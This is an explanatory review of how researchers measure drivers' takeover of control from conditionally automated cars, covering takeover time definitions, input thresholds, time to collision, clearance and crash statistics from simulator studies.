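# Measuring how well drivers take back control from automated driving, and the case for a standard framework

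## The takeover and what counts as performance

In a takeover, a driver resumes control of a car that has been driving itself. Some cars can do all the driving on certain roads, so the person behind the wheel may read or watch a film, but that person must still take over in conditions the automation cannot handle. Research on how well people do this has grown quickly since about 2010. Much of it uses driving simulators, where experimenters can stage the same emergency for every volunteer and judge the takeover from recordings of the pedals, the steering, the driver's gaze and the car's path. Whether a takeover counts as good or bad can depend on which measures they calculate from those recordings.

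The engineering association SAE International sets out the usual vocabulary in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. Level 3 is conditional automation: the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as dense traffic on a motorway, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe stop without help, and at Level 5 it can do so wherever a human could drive. The driver's duty to take over makes Level 3 awkward. SAE International compares that duty to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can notice without watching it beforehand.

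The system boundary is the place or moment at which the automation can no longer handle the driving. It can be a crash scene across the lane, a long stretch of missing lane markings or a failed radar sensor. The takeover request is the system's signal to the driver to resume control. In many experiments it is a tone together with an icon on the instrument panel. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The non-driving task is whatever the driver does while the automation drives. Experimenters often replace books and films with a standardised laboratory task so that every participant faces the same distraction.

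### One takeover, step by step

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, staged a takeover that did much to shape later research. In a simulator, 32 BMW employees did a visual search task on a screen while travelling at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. A vehicle ahead hid a crash in their lane, then swerved away just as a tone sounded and an icon appeared. At that moment, half the drivers were 7 seconds from the wreck and the other half were 5 seconds away.

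The response begins when the driver's gaze leaves the task. The driver's eyes then settle on the road, their hands reach the wheel, and they make the first deliberate input. Gold and colleagues identified this input by a threshold of 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle or 10 percent of brake-pedal position. They reasoned that smaller steering movements only steady the car and lighter braking hardly slows it. In the 7-second group, the first braking input came 3.10 seconds after the request on average, and the first steering input 3.65 seconds. The automation switched off at the first deliberate input, and the driver carried out an emergency stop or lane change manually. The sequence ends when manual driving is stable. The stages can overlap, since a driver may still be checking a mirror with both hands on the wheel. Researchers use different stages as the end point of takeover time.

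The last stage of the transition is the vaguest. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 300 papers, places the end of the transition at the point where the driver has stabilised the car's path, but leaves open how to measure this. The review also found that some papers use "takeover" for the driver's part and others use it for the whole exchange between car and driver. It proposes keeping "takeover" for the side that gains control and "handover" for the side that gives it up.

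The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the system boundary, or to the collision, if nobody acts. The request, the response and the manoeuvre all have to fit inside it. *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality* (Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues, 2014) gives a typical case. A car travels at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, towards an obstacle that blocks its lane 233 metres ahead, so the time budget is 7 seconds.

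The driver uses up part of this budget before starting to respond. After 3 seconds the car in the example has covered 100 metres, so 133 metres remain. To stop in that distance the driver must brake at a steady 4.2 m/s². A driver who starts braking only after 5 seconds has 67 metres left and needs 8.3 m/s², which is not far from the braking limit of about 11 m/s² in Radlmayr's simulator. A late start therefore forces a harsher manoeuvre, even if the driver does everything right from then on.

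In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles. They express the same relation by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget to get the time left for the manoeuvre. The experiments they tabulate use budgets from 2 to 60 seconds, and 7 seconds is a common choice. Results found with one budget may not hold for another.

### Types of transition

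Drivers can also take control without a request from the system. They may simply want to drive, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires that they can override the system at any time. Maggi and colleagues cite an older classification that sorts transitions by who initiates them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. Most takeover research concerns mandatory transitions that the system initiates and that leave the driver in control. A driver-initiated takeover has no request from which to start timing and often no system boundary ahead, so neither takeover time nor time budget applies in the usual sense.

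The United Nations regulation divides the events that trigger a takeover request into planned ones, such as the exit where the car will leave the motorway, and unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. For a planned event, the system must make the request early enough for the car to stop by itself before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

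An unplanned takeover is not always urgent, because sensors may detect a band of rain well ahead. Urgency depends mainly on the time available. Liang and colleagues class a time budget of 8 seconds or less as high urgency, 8 to 15 seconds as medium, and 15 seconds or more as low. They also class a situation with no foreseeable risk of collision as low urgency.

Whether a slow response is a problem depends on how urgent the takeover is. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control than drivers under pressure, depending on the non-driving task. A driver who finishes reading a paragraph and looks around before taking the wheel has done nothing wrong if the motorway exit is still far ahead, but the same delay in front of a blocked lane could end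 in a crash.

### Four things called performance

Researchers use the word "performance" for at least four things. The first is how fast the driver acted, which takeover time is meant to measure. The second is how safe the result was, including whether the car hit anything and, if not, how near it came. The third is how well the driver controlled the vehicle, for instance whether the car held its lane and slowed without violent braking. The fourth is how the driver felt, including stress, effort and comfort. "Takeover quality" usually covers safety and control, and "takeover performance" combines that quality with takeover time. The driver's feelings are a borderline part of the concept, and Liang and colleagues prefer the phrase "takeover outcomes" in order to include them.

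A faster takeover can be a worse one. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds of warning first braked after 2.06 seconds, about a second sooner than those given 7 seconds. But they checked mirrors and blind spots less often, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Peak acceleration is weaker evidence that the faster takeovers were worse. It averaged 6.81 m/s² in the 5-second group and 5.67 m/s² in the 7-second group, but the difference was not statistically significant with 15 and 13 drivers.

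In the experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, too, faster responses were not always safer. They compared drivers doing a visual search task, drivers doing a memory task, and a group who drove manually throughout. In the hardest of four situations, a wreck blocked the middle lane and other vehicles filled the lanes on both sides. The visual-search group acted slightly sooner on average than the memory group (2.71 seconds against 2.92) but had significantly more collisions. With 16 drivers in each group, a few crashes more or less would change that comparison.

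The same indicators gave consistent results for the traffic situations. In the crowded situation, time to collision (the time until impact if the car keeps its present speed and path) was lowest and braking was hardest, and drivers rated that situation the most critical. A study could therefore reach the same conclusion about traffic with any of these measures, but its conclusion about the two tasks would depend on which one it reported.

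Safety can also conflict with comfort. A driver who brakes abruptly may keep a wide margin to the obstacle but find the takeover unpleasant. Liang and colleagues therefore warn that the margin alone can be a misleading measure of the driver's experience.

### The driver's state before the request

Drowsiness and distraction often appear in the same studies as reaction times and crashes, but they describe the driver before the takeover request. They may explain why a takeover went badly, but they are not evidence that it did. Liang and colleagues distinguish three states that are easily confused. Drowsiness is a strong inclination to sleep. Fatigue is exhaustion from mental effort or long monotony, and a fatigued driver need not be sleepy. Arousal is the nervous system's general level of activation, and it can be too high as well as too low, since a startled driver may overreact.

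Morales-Alvarez, Sipele and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Driving*, report findings that drivers can remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after a highly distracting task, far longer than the 7 seconds many experiments allow for a takeover. A driver may therefore have eyes on the road and hands on the wheel while still distracted.

Cars can check the driver's state before a takeover, and UN Regulation No. 157 requires it. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have confirmed availability within the previous 30 seconds. This check predicts whether the driver is ready to take over, but only the takeover can show whether the prediction was right. A study that scored drowsy drivers as poor performers because they were drowsy would assume the link between drowsiness and performance that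 it should test.

The same instrument, such as a heart-rate sensor, can measure how sleepy a driver was before the takeover request or how much strain the takeover caused afterward. Which it measures depends on when researchers take the reading and what they compare it with.

### What an indicator is

The simulator records data such as pedal position, steering angle and distance to the next car. It does not record safety, control or strain directly, so researchers infer them from indicators, which are quantities calculated from the data and treated as signs of takeover performance. These inferences can be wrong, and two tests help to check them.

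The first test of an indicator is validity, meaning whether it measures what researchers take it to measure. Liang and colleagues mention a study that used the variability of the steering-wheel angle as a sign of workload. A driver under strain may well steer unevenly, but so does a relaxed driver who changes lanes, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from this number alone. Validity also depends on the situation. Gold and colleagues interpreted heavy braking as a sign that the driver had too little time, which makes sense when the next lane is free. In the crowded situation studied by Radlmayr and colleagues, drivers could at first only brake.

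The second is reliability, meaning that the indicator gives the same result when somebody repeats the measurement. The same person might drive the same situation again, or a second analyst might redo the calculation from the same recording. Repeating the drive is difficult with takeovers, because a driver who has already had one takeover request expects the next.

An indicator can do well on reliability and poorly on validity, or the reverse. The moment when the hands touch the wheel is simple to record, and two analysts should agree on it. But Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to become physically ready hardly differed between takeover scenarios, so this indicator may reveal little about how hard a takeover was or how well the driver coped. Liang and colleagues rate physiological signals high on validity, but warn that they need careful interpretation.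 They rate these signals only medium on robustness, which is closely related to reliability, because noise and surroundings disturb them.

Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover performance, and researchers have not agreed on a standard one.

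## Takeover time

Takeover time looks like the simplest of these indicators. It is the time from the takeover request until the driver takes over. Researchers largely agree on the starting point, but they have used every stage of the driver's response as the end point.

### The intervals after the request

The earliest event is the driver's first glance away from the non-driving task. Gold and colleagues defined the gaze reaction as the time from the takeover request to this first saccade, a rapid jump of the eyes. A short gaze reaction shows that the driver noticed the request, but the driver may have looked at the icon on the instrument panel rather than at the road.

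Researchers also time the driver's first glance at the road. Gold and colleagues accepted any glance at the scenery, whereas *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* (Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, 2017) required a glance at the middle of the car's own lane. Neither glance proves that the driver has understood the situation. The measure also cannot be used for drivers who are already looking at the road. In the emergency staged for *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015), 27 of 89 drivers had their eyes on the road before the request came, so the experimenters had to leave them out of the comparison of glance times.

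Hands-on time ends when the driver first touches the steering wheel, and researchers time the feet and pedals in the same way. Kuehn and colleagues measured both from video at 25 frames per second. Zeeb and colleagues inferred hand contact from tiny movements of the wheel. Either method shows that the driver is physically ready to act, but not that they have chosen an action.

Control formally passes to the driver when they switch the automation off. The time until then depends partly on the car's design, since drivers may have to pull a lever, press a button or touch a pedal. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, a review of the indicators in use, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this interval "notification response time" and distinguish it from takeover time. The distinction is useful because a driver can switch the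 automation off without knowing what to do next.

Takeover time in the stricter sense ends at the first deliberate steering or pedal input. Unlike the earlier intervals, it includes the time the driver needs to decide on an action. It does not measure whether the decision was right, and its accuracy depends on how well the rule for identifying deliberate inputs excludes accidental ones.

Kuehn and colleagues tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator, some of whom played Tetris on a tablet until they were asked to take over. Nine in ten of these players had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched the system off after 7 to 8 seconds. It took 12 to 15 seconds for nine in ten to look at a mirror and the speedometer. Some drivers were therefore in control for several seconds before they knew what was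 behind them.

The longest interval ends when the driver finishes the manoeuvre, for example when the centre of the car crosses the line into the next lane. This covers the whole response, but it depends on traffic as well as the driver's speed. In Radlmayr and colleagues' crowded scenario, the neighbouring vehicles made room only 2 to 3 seconds after the request, so even a perfect driver had to wait. A driver who changes lanes gently also gets a longer time than one who swerves.

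### Two readings of "the start of manual driving"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO 21959, 2020) defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret the start of manual driving in two ways. Some take it to mean physical readiness, such as having hands on the wheel or pressing the manual-driving button. Others take it to mean conscious control, which begins with the first meaningful steering or pedal input.

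Measured takeover time can more than double depending on whether it ends when the driver switches to manual mode or when the driver first moves the pedals or wheel past a set threshold. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, recorded both moments in the same takeovers. Thirty drivers watched videos on a tablet while their simulated car followed another at 80 km/h. When asked to take over, they pressed a button for manual mode and began to drive. Across 540 takeovers, drivers pressed the button after 3.12 seconds on average. They took another 3.89 seconds to move a pedal by more than 10 percent of its range or turn the wheel by more than 2 degrees, for a total of about 7 seconds.

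The measured effect of urgency also depends on whether takeover time ends at the button press or at the first real input. In Peng's scenarios, the car ahead either kept its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². This made no detectable difference to how quickly drivers pressed the button, but the time from the button press to the first real input fell from 5.29 seconds when the car ahead kept its speed to 3.65 seconds when it braked at 2 m/s² and 2.73 seconds at 4 m/s².

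However, the 5.29 seconds need not mean that drivers lacked control. A driver following a car at a steady speed on a straight motorway can have both hands on the wheel and full attention on the road and still have nothing to correct. A threshold for steering or pedal movement can therefore indicate conscious control only when the situation requires the driver to act.

Liang and colleagues prefer the conscious-control interpretation, partly because physical readiness hardly varied in some studies. Zeeb and colleagues found something similar in a staged emergency. They grouped drivers by how often and how long each had looked away from the road in the minute before the request. The drivers' hands reached the wheel after 1.14 seconds on average, with no significant difference between the three groups. But drivers who had looked up regularly began to brake after 1.63 seconds, compared with 2.31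 seconds for those who had hardly looked up. The crash rate was 15 percent among the regular lookers and 45 percent among those who had hardly looked up.

These drivers did their task using a knob in the centre console, so they had nothing to put down. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that holding a device lengthened takeover time by 1.33 seconds on average. Hands-on time may therefore be a useful measure of how much a phone or tablet physically delays the driver, even if it shows little about how well the driver understands the situation.

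The time to a driver's first deliberate input can also fail to show how well they take over. In a later experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues gave 79 drivers undemanding takeovers after they had written an email, read the news, watched a video or done nothing. The tasks had little or no effect on how soon drivers intervened, but those who had been reading or watching strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane.

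Studies also use the same or similar names for different intervals, so results that appear to measure the same thing may not be comparable. Cao and colleagues found that one study used "reaction time" for the interval to the start of the manoeuvre and another used it for hands-on time. In Peng's experiment, "takeover reaction time" ends when the driver presses a button.

### How large an input counts

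Researchers who choose conscious control must decide how large an input must be to count as deliberate. Cao and colleagues list ten rules from the literature. The last column of the table shows when a driver turning the wheel at a steady 10 degrees per second would cross each steering limit.

| Steering-wheel angle | Brake pedal travel | Time to cross the steering limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25° | none | 0.025 s |
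| 1° | 1% | 0.1 s |
| 1° | 10% | 0.1 s |
| 1.4° | 9.2% (or 3.2% of accelerator travel) | 0.14 s |
| 2° | 10% | 0.2 s |
| 3° | none | 0.3 s |
| 5° | none | 0.5 s |
| 8° | 0.1% | 0.8 s |
| 10° | none | 1.0 s |
| none | 0.036% | not applicable |

If this driver begins to turn the wheel exactly 2 seconds after the request, the takeover time is 2.025 seconds with a limit of 0.25 degrees, 2.2 seconds with 2 degrees and 3.0 seconds with 10 degrees. The choice of limit alone changes the result by almost a second. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of 1 second between experimental conditions as a strong effect.

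The error also changes with the situation, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. A hurried driver who turns the wheel at 50 degrees per second reaches 10 degrees in 0.2 seconds, while the calm driver needs 1.0 second. If both start turning at the same moment, a 10-degree limit makes the calm driver look 0.8 seconds slower, and a 2-degree limit reduces this false difference to 0.16 seconds. A high limit therefore exaggerates how much urgency speeds drivers up.

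A very low limit picks up movements that have nothing to do with the manoeuvre. Happee, Gold and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres*, reanalysed 243 evasive manoeuvres from the experiments by Gold and Radlmayr. In some of them, the wheel moved slightly when the driver's hands landed on it, well before any lane change. Happee and colleagues therefore searched backwards for the last onset of steering before the car entered a new lane or reached its highest sideways speed. They started from the usual limit of 2 degrees but had to lower it for gentle manoeuvres, because some drivers got round the obstacle without turning the wheel by more than about 3 degrees. A 10-degree limit would have given no steering time for those drivers.

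Happee and colleagues also tested how the brake limit changes the result. When they counted any pedal movement, they found braking in 188 of the 243 events. For the same driver behaviour, the number fell to 174 at a limit of 5 percent of pedal travel, 152 at 10 percent, 128 at 20 percent and 96 at 30 percent. Response times looked similar with any limit up to 10 percent, but from 15 percent upwards they detected some braking late or not at all.

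Happee and colleagues chose a brake pedal threshold of 10 percent to exclude tentative braking. At that pedal position the car slows at 2.3 m/s², and from 120 km/h it needs about 240 metres to stop even with no reaction time. The obstacles were 233 or 167 metres away, so a driver who pressed no harder would still have hit them. This reasoning applies to emergencies. For less critical situations they recommend a threshold of 1 percent, following advice from SAE International for drivers whose foot is not on the pedal at the start.

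Measured takeover time also depends on which pedals a rule counts, and only one of the ten rules mentions the accelerator. In Peng's experiment, most drivers first responded by accelerating when the car ahead kept its speed. With a rule that counted only steering and braking, Peng and colleagues would have timed those drivers at a later input or not at all.

In their review, Zhang and colleagues misread the end point of takeover time in Zeeb's 2015 experiment, citing a steering acceleration threshold of 5 degrees per second squared. Zeeb and colleagues used that threshold to detect hands on the wheel, and measured takeover time to the moment the brake pedal reached 10 percent of its travel.

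### How long drivers take

The largest collection of takeover times, by Zhang and colleagues, contains 520 averages from 4,556 participants. The averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Each one summarises a group of drivers in one experimental condition, though later papers sometimes describe the figures as 520 takeovers. Individual takeover times must therefore vary more widely. The averages from Level 2 systems have a mean of 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above.

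The shortest and longest average takeover times come from very different tasks. The shortest, 0.87 seconds, is from an experiment in which drivers had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. The longest is from one in which the car announced the takeover with a 60-second countdown.

More recent simulator experiments mostly give averages near the middle of this range. Liang and colleagues list averages of 2.05 to 2.60 seconds from an experiment published in 2023 and 2.07 to 3.47 seconds from one published in 2024. They also cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers and calculate its average as 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the simulator average, but the drivers and situations also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the simulator.

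Practice affects takeover time about as much as any factor experimenters deliberately vary. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were about 1 second faster in their second takeover than in their first. An average over many takeovers per driver, such as the 18 in Peng's study, therefore describes practised drivers.

### Why averages mislead

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side because they must be above zero but have no upper limit. This pulls the mean above the median. In 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found means about 12 percent higher than medians.

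The ratio of mean to median can be used to estimate how long the slowest drivers take if one group's times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed. The ratio is then e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A ratio of 1.123, the exact figure from Zhang and colleagues, gives a σ of about 0.48. If the mean is 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.4 seconds and about 60 percent of drivers are faster than the mean. The 95th percentile, the time by which 95 percent of drivers have responded, is 5.3 seconds, and the 99th is 7.4 seconds. With a time budget of 7 seconds, more than one driver in a hundred would reach the obstacle before doing anything. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a 99th percentile of only 6.0 seconds.

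In small groups, a single driver can distort the mean. Gold and colleagues had a manual baseline of five drivers for their 5-second condition. One of them, perhaps by chance, intervened 3.7 seconds before the wreck came into view, which lowered the group's mean intervention time from 1.23 to 0.24 seconds.

Takeover times vary especially widely when drivers are not under pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied 26 people in such takeovers. The drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* in the engineering magazine Eureka. Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to consider this range and not only the average.

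A useful report would give the median takeover time for the typical driver, the 90th or 95th percentile for slow drivers, and the number who never responded. That number matters because researchers often leave these drivers out, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, makes the mean too low. If one driver in a group of 20 never responds, the researcher can rank that driver last and still calculate the median and the 90th percentile, but not the mean. In a simulator study by Kuehn and colleagues, some drivers did not take over within 10 seconds, and the car stopped by itself.

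High percentiles need large samples, though. Many of the studies collected by Zhang and colleagues had about 20 participants, so the 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two people. The mean carries some information about the tail, since conditions with longer mean times tended to have larger standard deviations (a correlation of 0.82). But Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from far rarer cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover so that others can pool the data and study the tail.

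### Is faster better?

A driver who touches the brake early may only be switching the system off. Kuehn and colleagues therefore recorded any pressure on the brake pedal as switching off, and counted it as braking only when the pedal moved more than 10 percent of its travel. Even firm braking does not prove that the driver has decided what to do, since drivers may brake to gain time to think.

Drivers also tend to respond later when they have more time. Within the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, longer time budgets lengthened takeover time by 1.35 seconds on average. In the 2024 experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 seconds with 15. But in an experiment with budgets of 4.5 and 7.5 seconds, drivers were slightly faster with the longer budget.

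Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over. Motivation might also explain why the pooled studies show no clear effect of age on takeover time, although people process information more slowly with age.

Ranking systems by takeover time alone would favour those that warn late. In the 2024 experiment, drivers with a 3-second budget had the shortest average takeover time but only 0.9 seconds left before the boundary. Those with 11 seconds took longer to respond but had 7.5 seconds left. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 2 extra seconds made their first input 0.8 seconds later, which left 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

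How quickly drivers respond matters when they face the same emergency with the same time budget. In the experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, traffic blocked the next lane, so drivers could avoid a crash only by braking, and the group that braked latest crashed most often. Peng and colleagues found that a shorter time between the button press and the driver's first input lowered the risk of a close approach to the car ahead.

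Takeover time is most useful as a lower limit on the time budget. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and, later, Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues calculate from ten experiments an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds in the budgets the experimenters recommended. On those figures, the driver's first input comes less than a third of the way through an adequate time budget.

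## Time to collision, clearance and crashes

After the driver's first input, how close the car comes to the obstacle depends on what the driver does in the time left. Researchers measure this closeness in seconds or metres, or count the drivers who hit something. Most experiments produce few crashes, so researchers rely heavily on surrogate safety measures, which measure how near a drive came to a crash.

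### Seconds and metres

The best-known surrogate is time to collision (TTC), the time until impact if the vehicle keeps its present speed and path. For a stationary obstacle it is the distance d divided by the speed v:

TTC = d / v

At the takeover request, TTC equals the time budget. It then falls by one second every second until the driver brakes or steers clear. Researchers usually report the minimum TTC, the smallest value within the measurement window.

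If the obstacle is moving, v becomes the closing speed, the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. *PRISMA* (2023), a paper on deriving safety measures from driving data, points out that TTC therefore applies only while one object is approaching another. Time headway does not have this restriction, because it is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind another travelling at 28 m/s, has a time headway of 1 second but a TTC of 15 seconds, so the TTC does not show that the driver is following too closely. For a stationary obstacle, the two measures are equal.

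Enhanced TTC adds the car's present acceleration a, which is negative during braking:

Enhanced TTC = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a

Suppose a car is 100 metres from a wreck, travelling at 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) and braking at 2 m/s². Its TTC is 100 / 33.3 = 3.0 seconds. For enhanced TTC, v² is 1,111 and 2ad is −400, so the square root is 26.7 and the result is (−33.3 + 26.7) / −2 = 3.3 seconds. If the driver brakes harder than v²/2d, here 5.6 m/s², the car will stop before the wreck, the number under the root is negative and enhanced TTC is undefined. In one drive that Happee and colleagues plotted, it became undefined twice in two seconds as the driver varied the pressure on the pedal. They found enhanced TTC useful for seeing whether a particular driver was braking hard enough. It made little difference to the minimum value, because drivers were usually braking only lightly by the time they passed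 the obstacle.

Drivers can also estimate TTC by eye, because the obstacle's image grows as the car approaches, and the image's size divided by its rate of growth is approximately the TTC. Happee and colleagues calculated that, with a 7-second budget at 120 km/h, the image grows fast enough for a reasonable estimate only once TTC has dropped to about 5.5 seconds. For about the first 1.5 seconds after the request, drivers could therefore hardly judge by eye how urgent the situation was.

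Clearance is the smallest distance between the obstacle and the area that the car's body sweeps through, and a negative value means a collision. Clearance can be tiny even when TTC is long, for example when a driver slows early and then passes a wreck with 10 centimetres to spare. Happee and colleagues treated less than 0.25 metres as a near miss. They acknowledged that nobody knows what clearance is safe in an evasive manoeuvre, and used the normal variation in a car's lane position, about 0.2 metres, as a rough reference.

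Time to lane crossing is the sideways equivalent of time to collision, calculated by dividing the distance to the lane marking by the car's speed towards it. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres on each side, so if it drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s it will reach the line in 1.5 seconds. The measure suits slow drifts but not evasive lane changes, where it falls to zero however well the driver performs because the driver means to cross the line.

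### When the car leaves the collision path

The definition of TTC assumes that the vehicle keeps to its present path. This is simple when the driver can only brake, but a driver who steers keeps changing the path, and at some moment the car is no longer heading for the obstacle. Researchers have to decide when that moment comes, because they stop looking for the minimum TTC at that point.

Suppose a car 2 metres wide travels at 30 m/s in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, and an obstacle fills the lane ahead. When the obstacle is 60 metres away, the driver steers without braking, and the car moves sideways at a steady 2 m/s. The table gives the minimum TTC under three rules, ignoring the brief time the turn takes.

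| The search for the minimum ends when | Distance left | Minimum TTC |
|---|---|---|
| the car's heading points past the obstacle | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| the centre of the car crosses the lane marking | 34 m | 1.1 s |
| the whole front of the car is in the next lane | 19 m | 0.6 s |

Happee and colleagues applied the heading rule and the whole-front rule to the same 243 manoeuvres recorded in a driving simulator. The minimum TTC was on average 1.5 seconds longer under the heading rule. TTC fell below 1 second, a common definition of a critical event, in 21 percent of the manoeuvres (about 50) under the whole-front rule and in 1.7 percent (about four) under the heading rule.

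The heading rule is closer to the formal definition of TTC, but it needs precise heading data, which real vehicles often lack, and becomes complicated on curves. Happee and colleagues recommend the whole-front rule because they consider it more robust, though they say it may be somewhat conservative. In a quick scan of other studies of evasive manoeuvres, they found that most reported minimum TTC without explaining when the car counted as clear.

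The 1-second threshold is poorly suited to the whole-front rule. Happee and colleagues cite a handbook that puts the physical limit for swerving at a TTC of about 0.6 seconds and the practical limit for drivers at 1 second. These limits apply when a driver starts to swerve, but the whole-front rule uses the TTC when the swerve is nearly over, so a driver who started in good time may still have a short TTC at that point.

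Researchers must also decide what value to give a crash. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, recorded each crash as zero. They had 30 drivers take over when they were 5 seconds away from two crashed vehicles on a motorway curve. Ten could resume control only with the pedals, ten only with a button and ten only with the steering wheel. Three drivers crashed in the button group, one in the steering group and none in the pedal group. The mean minimum TTC was 1.35 seconds with the button, 1.81 with the wheel and 3.07 with the pedals.

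*Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) treated the minimum TTC of five crashes as "not applicable", which left the worst takeovers out of the average. Under that rule, the mean in Karimi's experiment would be 1.93 seconds for the button group and 2.01 for the steering group. The gap between the groups would shrink from almost half a second to less than a tenth, making the button look much safer than it was. Recording crashes as zero is better, but several zeros in a small group distort the mean, so reports should also give the median and the number of crashes.

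### What automation changed in 243 manoeuvres

A low TTC after a takeover may not be due to automation, because a driver who was steering all along might also have had one. Researchers can check this against a manual baseline, but Happee and colleagues found that most takeover experiments had none. They chose the experiments by Gold and Radlmayr because both included manual drivers and used the same moving-base simulator.

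Happee and colleagues took 185 manoeuvres from Radlmayr's three groups: manual drivers doing the memory task, and drivers using automation while doing either the memory task or the search task. With automation, drivers doing the memory task mostly kept their eyes on the road, while the search task kept drivers' eyes off it. Gold's experiment supplied 43 manoeuvres after automated driving with the search task and 15 by manual drivers with no extra task. In total, 77 manoeuvres were manual and 166 followed automation. Happee and colleagues left out drivers who made no evasive manoeuvre or used the hard shoulder to get past, but kept those who tried to evade and crashed. They measured from the request to 120 metres beyond the obstacle.

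Happee and colleagues calculated 19 indicators for each manoeuvre and checked which ones gave separate information. Standard and enhanced TTC were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.98 after automation. The heading and whole-front versions of TTC correlated at 0.79, so they ranked drivers similarly even though their values differed greatly. Clearance correlated with TTC at only 0.38, and they concluded that researchers should report both. The time of the first input correlated with TTC at about −0.46. Drivers who responded later tended to have shorter TTCs, but the delay explained only about a fifth of the variation.

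Happee and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effect of automation from those of traffic, practice and task type. Automation delayed the first input by 0.64 seconds and shortened the minimum TTC by 0.89 seconds under the whole-front rule. Drivers also steered harder after automation. Once the regression accounted for their later start, the difference in steering disappeared but the effect on TTC remained. Traffic had a larger effect on the minimum TTC than automation, shortening it by 1.49 seconds.

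Automation seems to have made drivers act later but hardly less precisely. In Radlmayr's experiment, the average clearance was 0.96 metres for manual drivers and 0.98 and 0.95 metres for the two automated groups. All three groups overshot the centre of the new lane by similar amounts and strayed onto the hard shoulder about as often. The worst cases may have differed, however, because clearances below 0.25 metres were more common after automation (p = 0.042). That result is fragile because the analysis included many comparisons. The simulator's screen also gave no stereoscopic depth, so drivers may have misjudged small distances in a way they would not on a road.

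In the two automated groups, drivers with the memory task first intervened after 2.40 seconds and drivers with the search task after 2.41 seconds. Despite these nearly identical takeover times, the mean minimum TTC was 2.37 seconds with the memory task and 1.94 seconds with the search task, a significant difference in the regression.

### Crashes and near-crashes

All four collisions in this data set came from automated drives with the search task and none from manual driving, but the difference between 4 crashes in 166 manoeuvres and 0 in 77 is not significant (p = 0.3). Two of the four drivers had stopped safely in front of the obstacle, then hit it while trying to drive round it at low speed, partly because the simulated car had no reverse gear.

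Crashes are the most direct evidence that a takeover failed, because counting them requires no threshold and no assumption about the car's path. They are also the weakest measure statistically, because each driver either crashes or doesn't, and in most experiments very few do.

If 20 drivers take over and nobody crashes, the true crash rate can still be substantial. With a true rate p, the chance of seeing no crash is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is 13.9 percent. Such a result is therefore compatible with a crash rate of almost one in seven takeovers.

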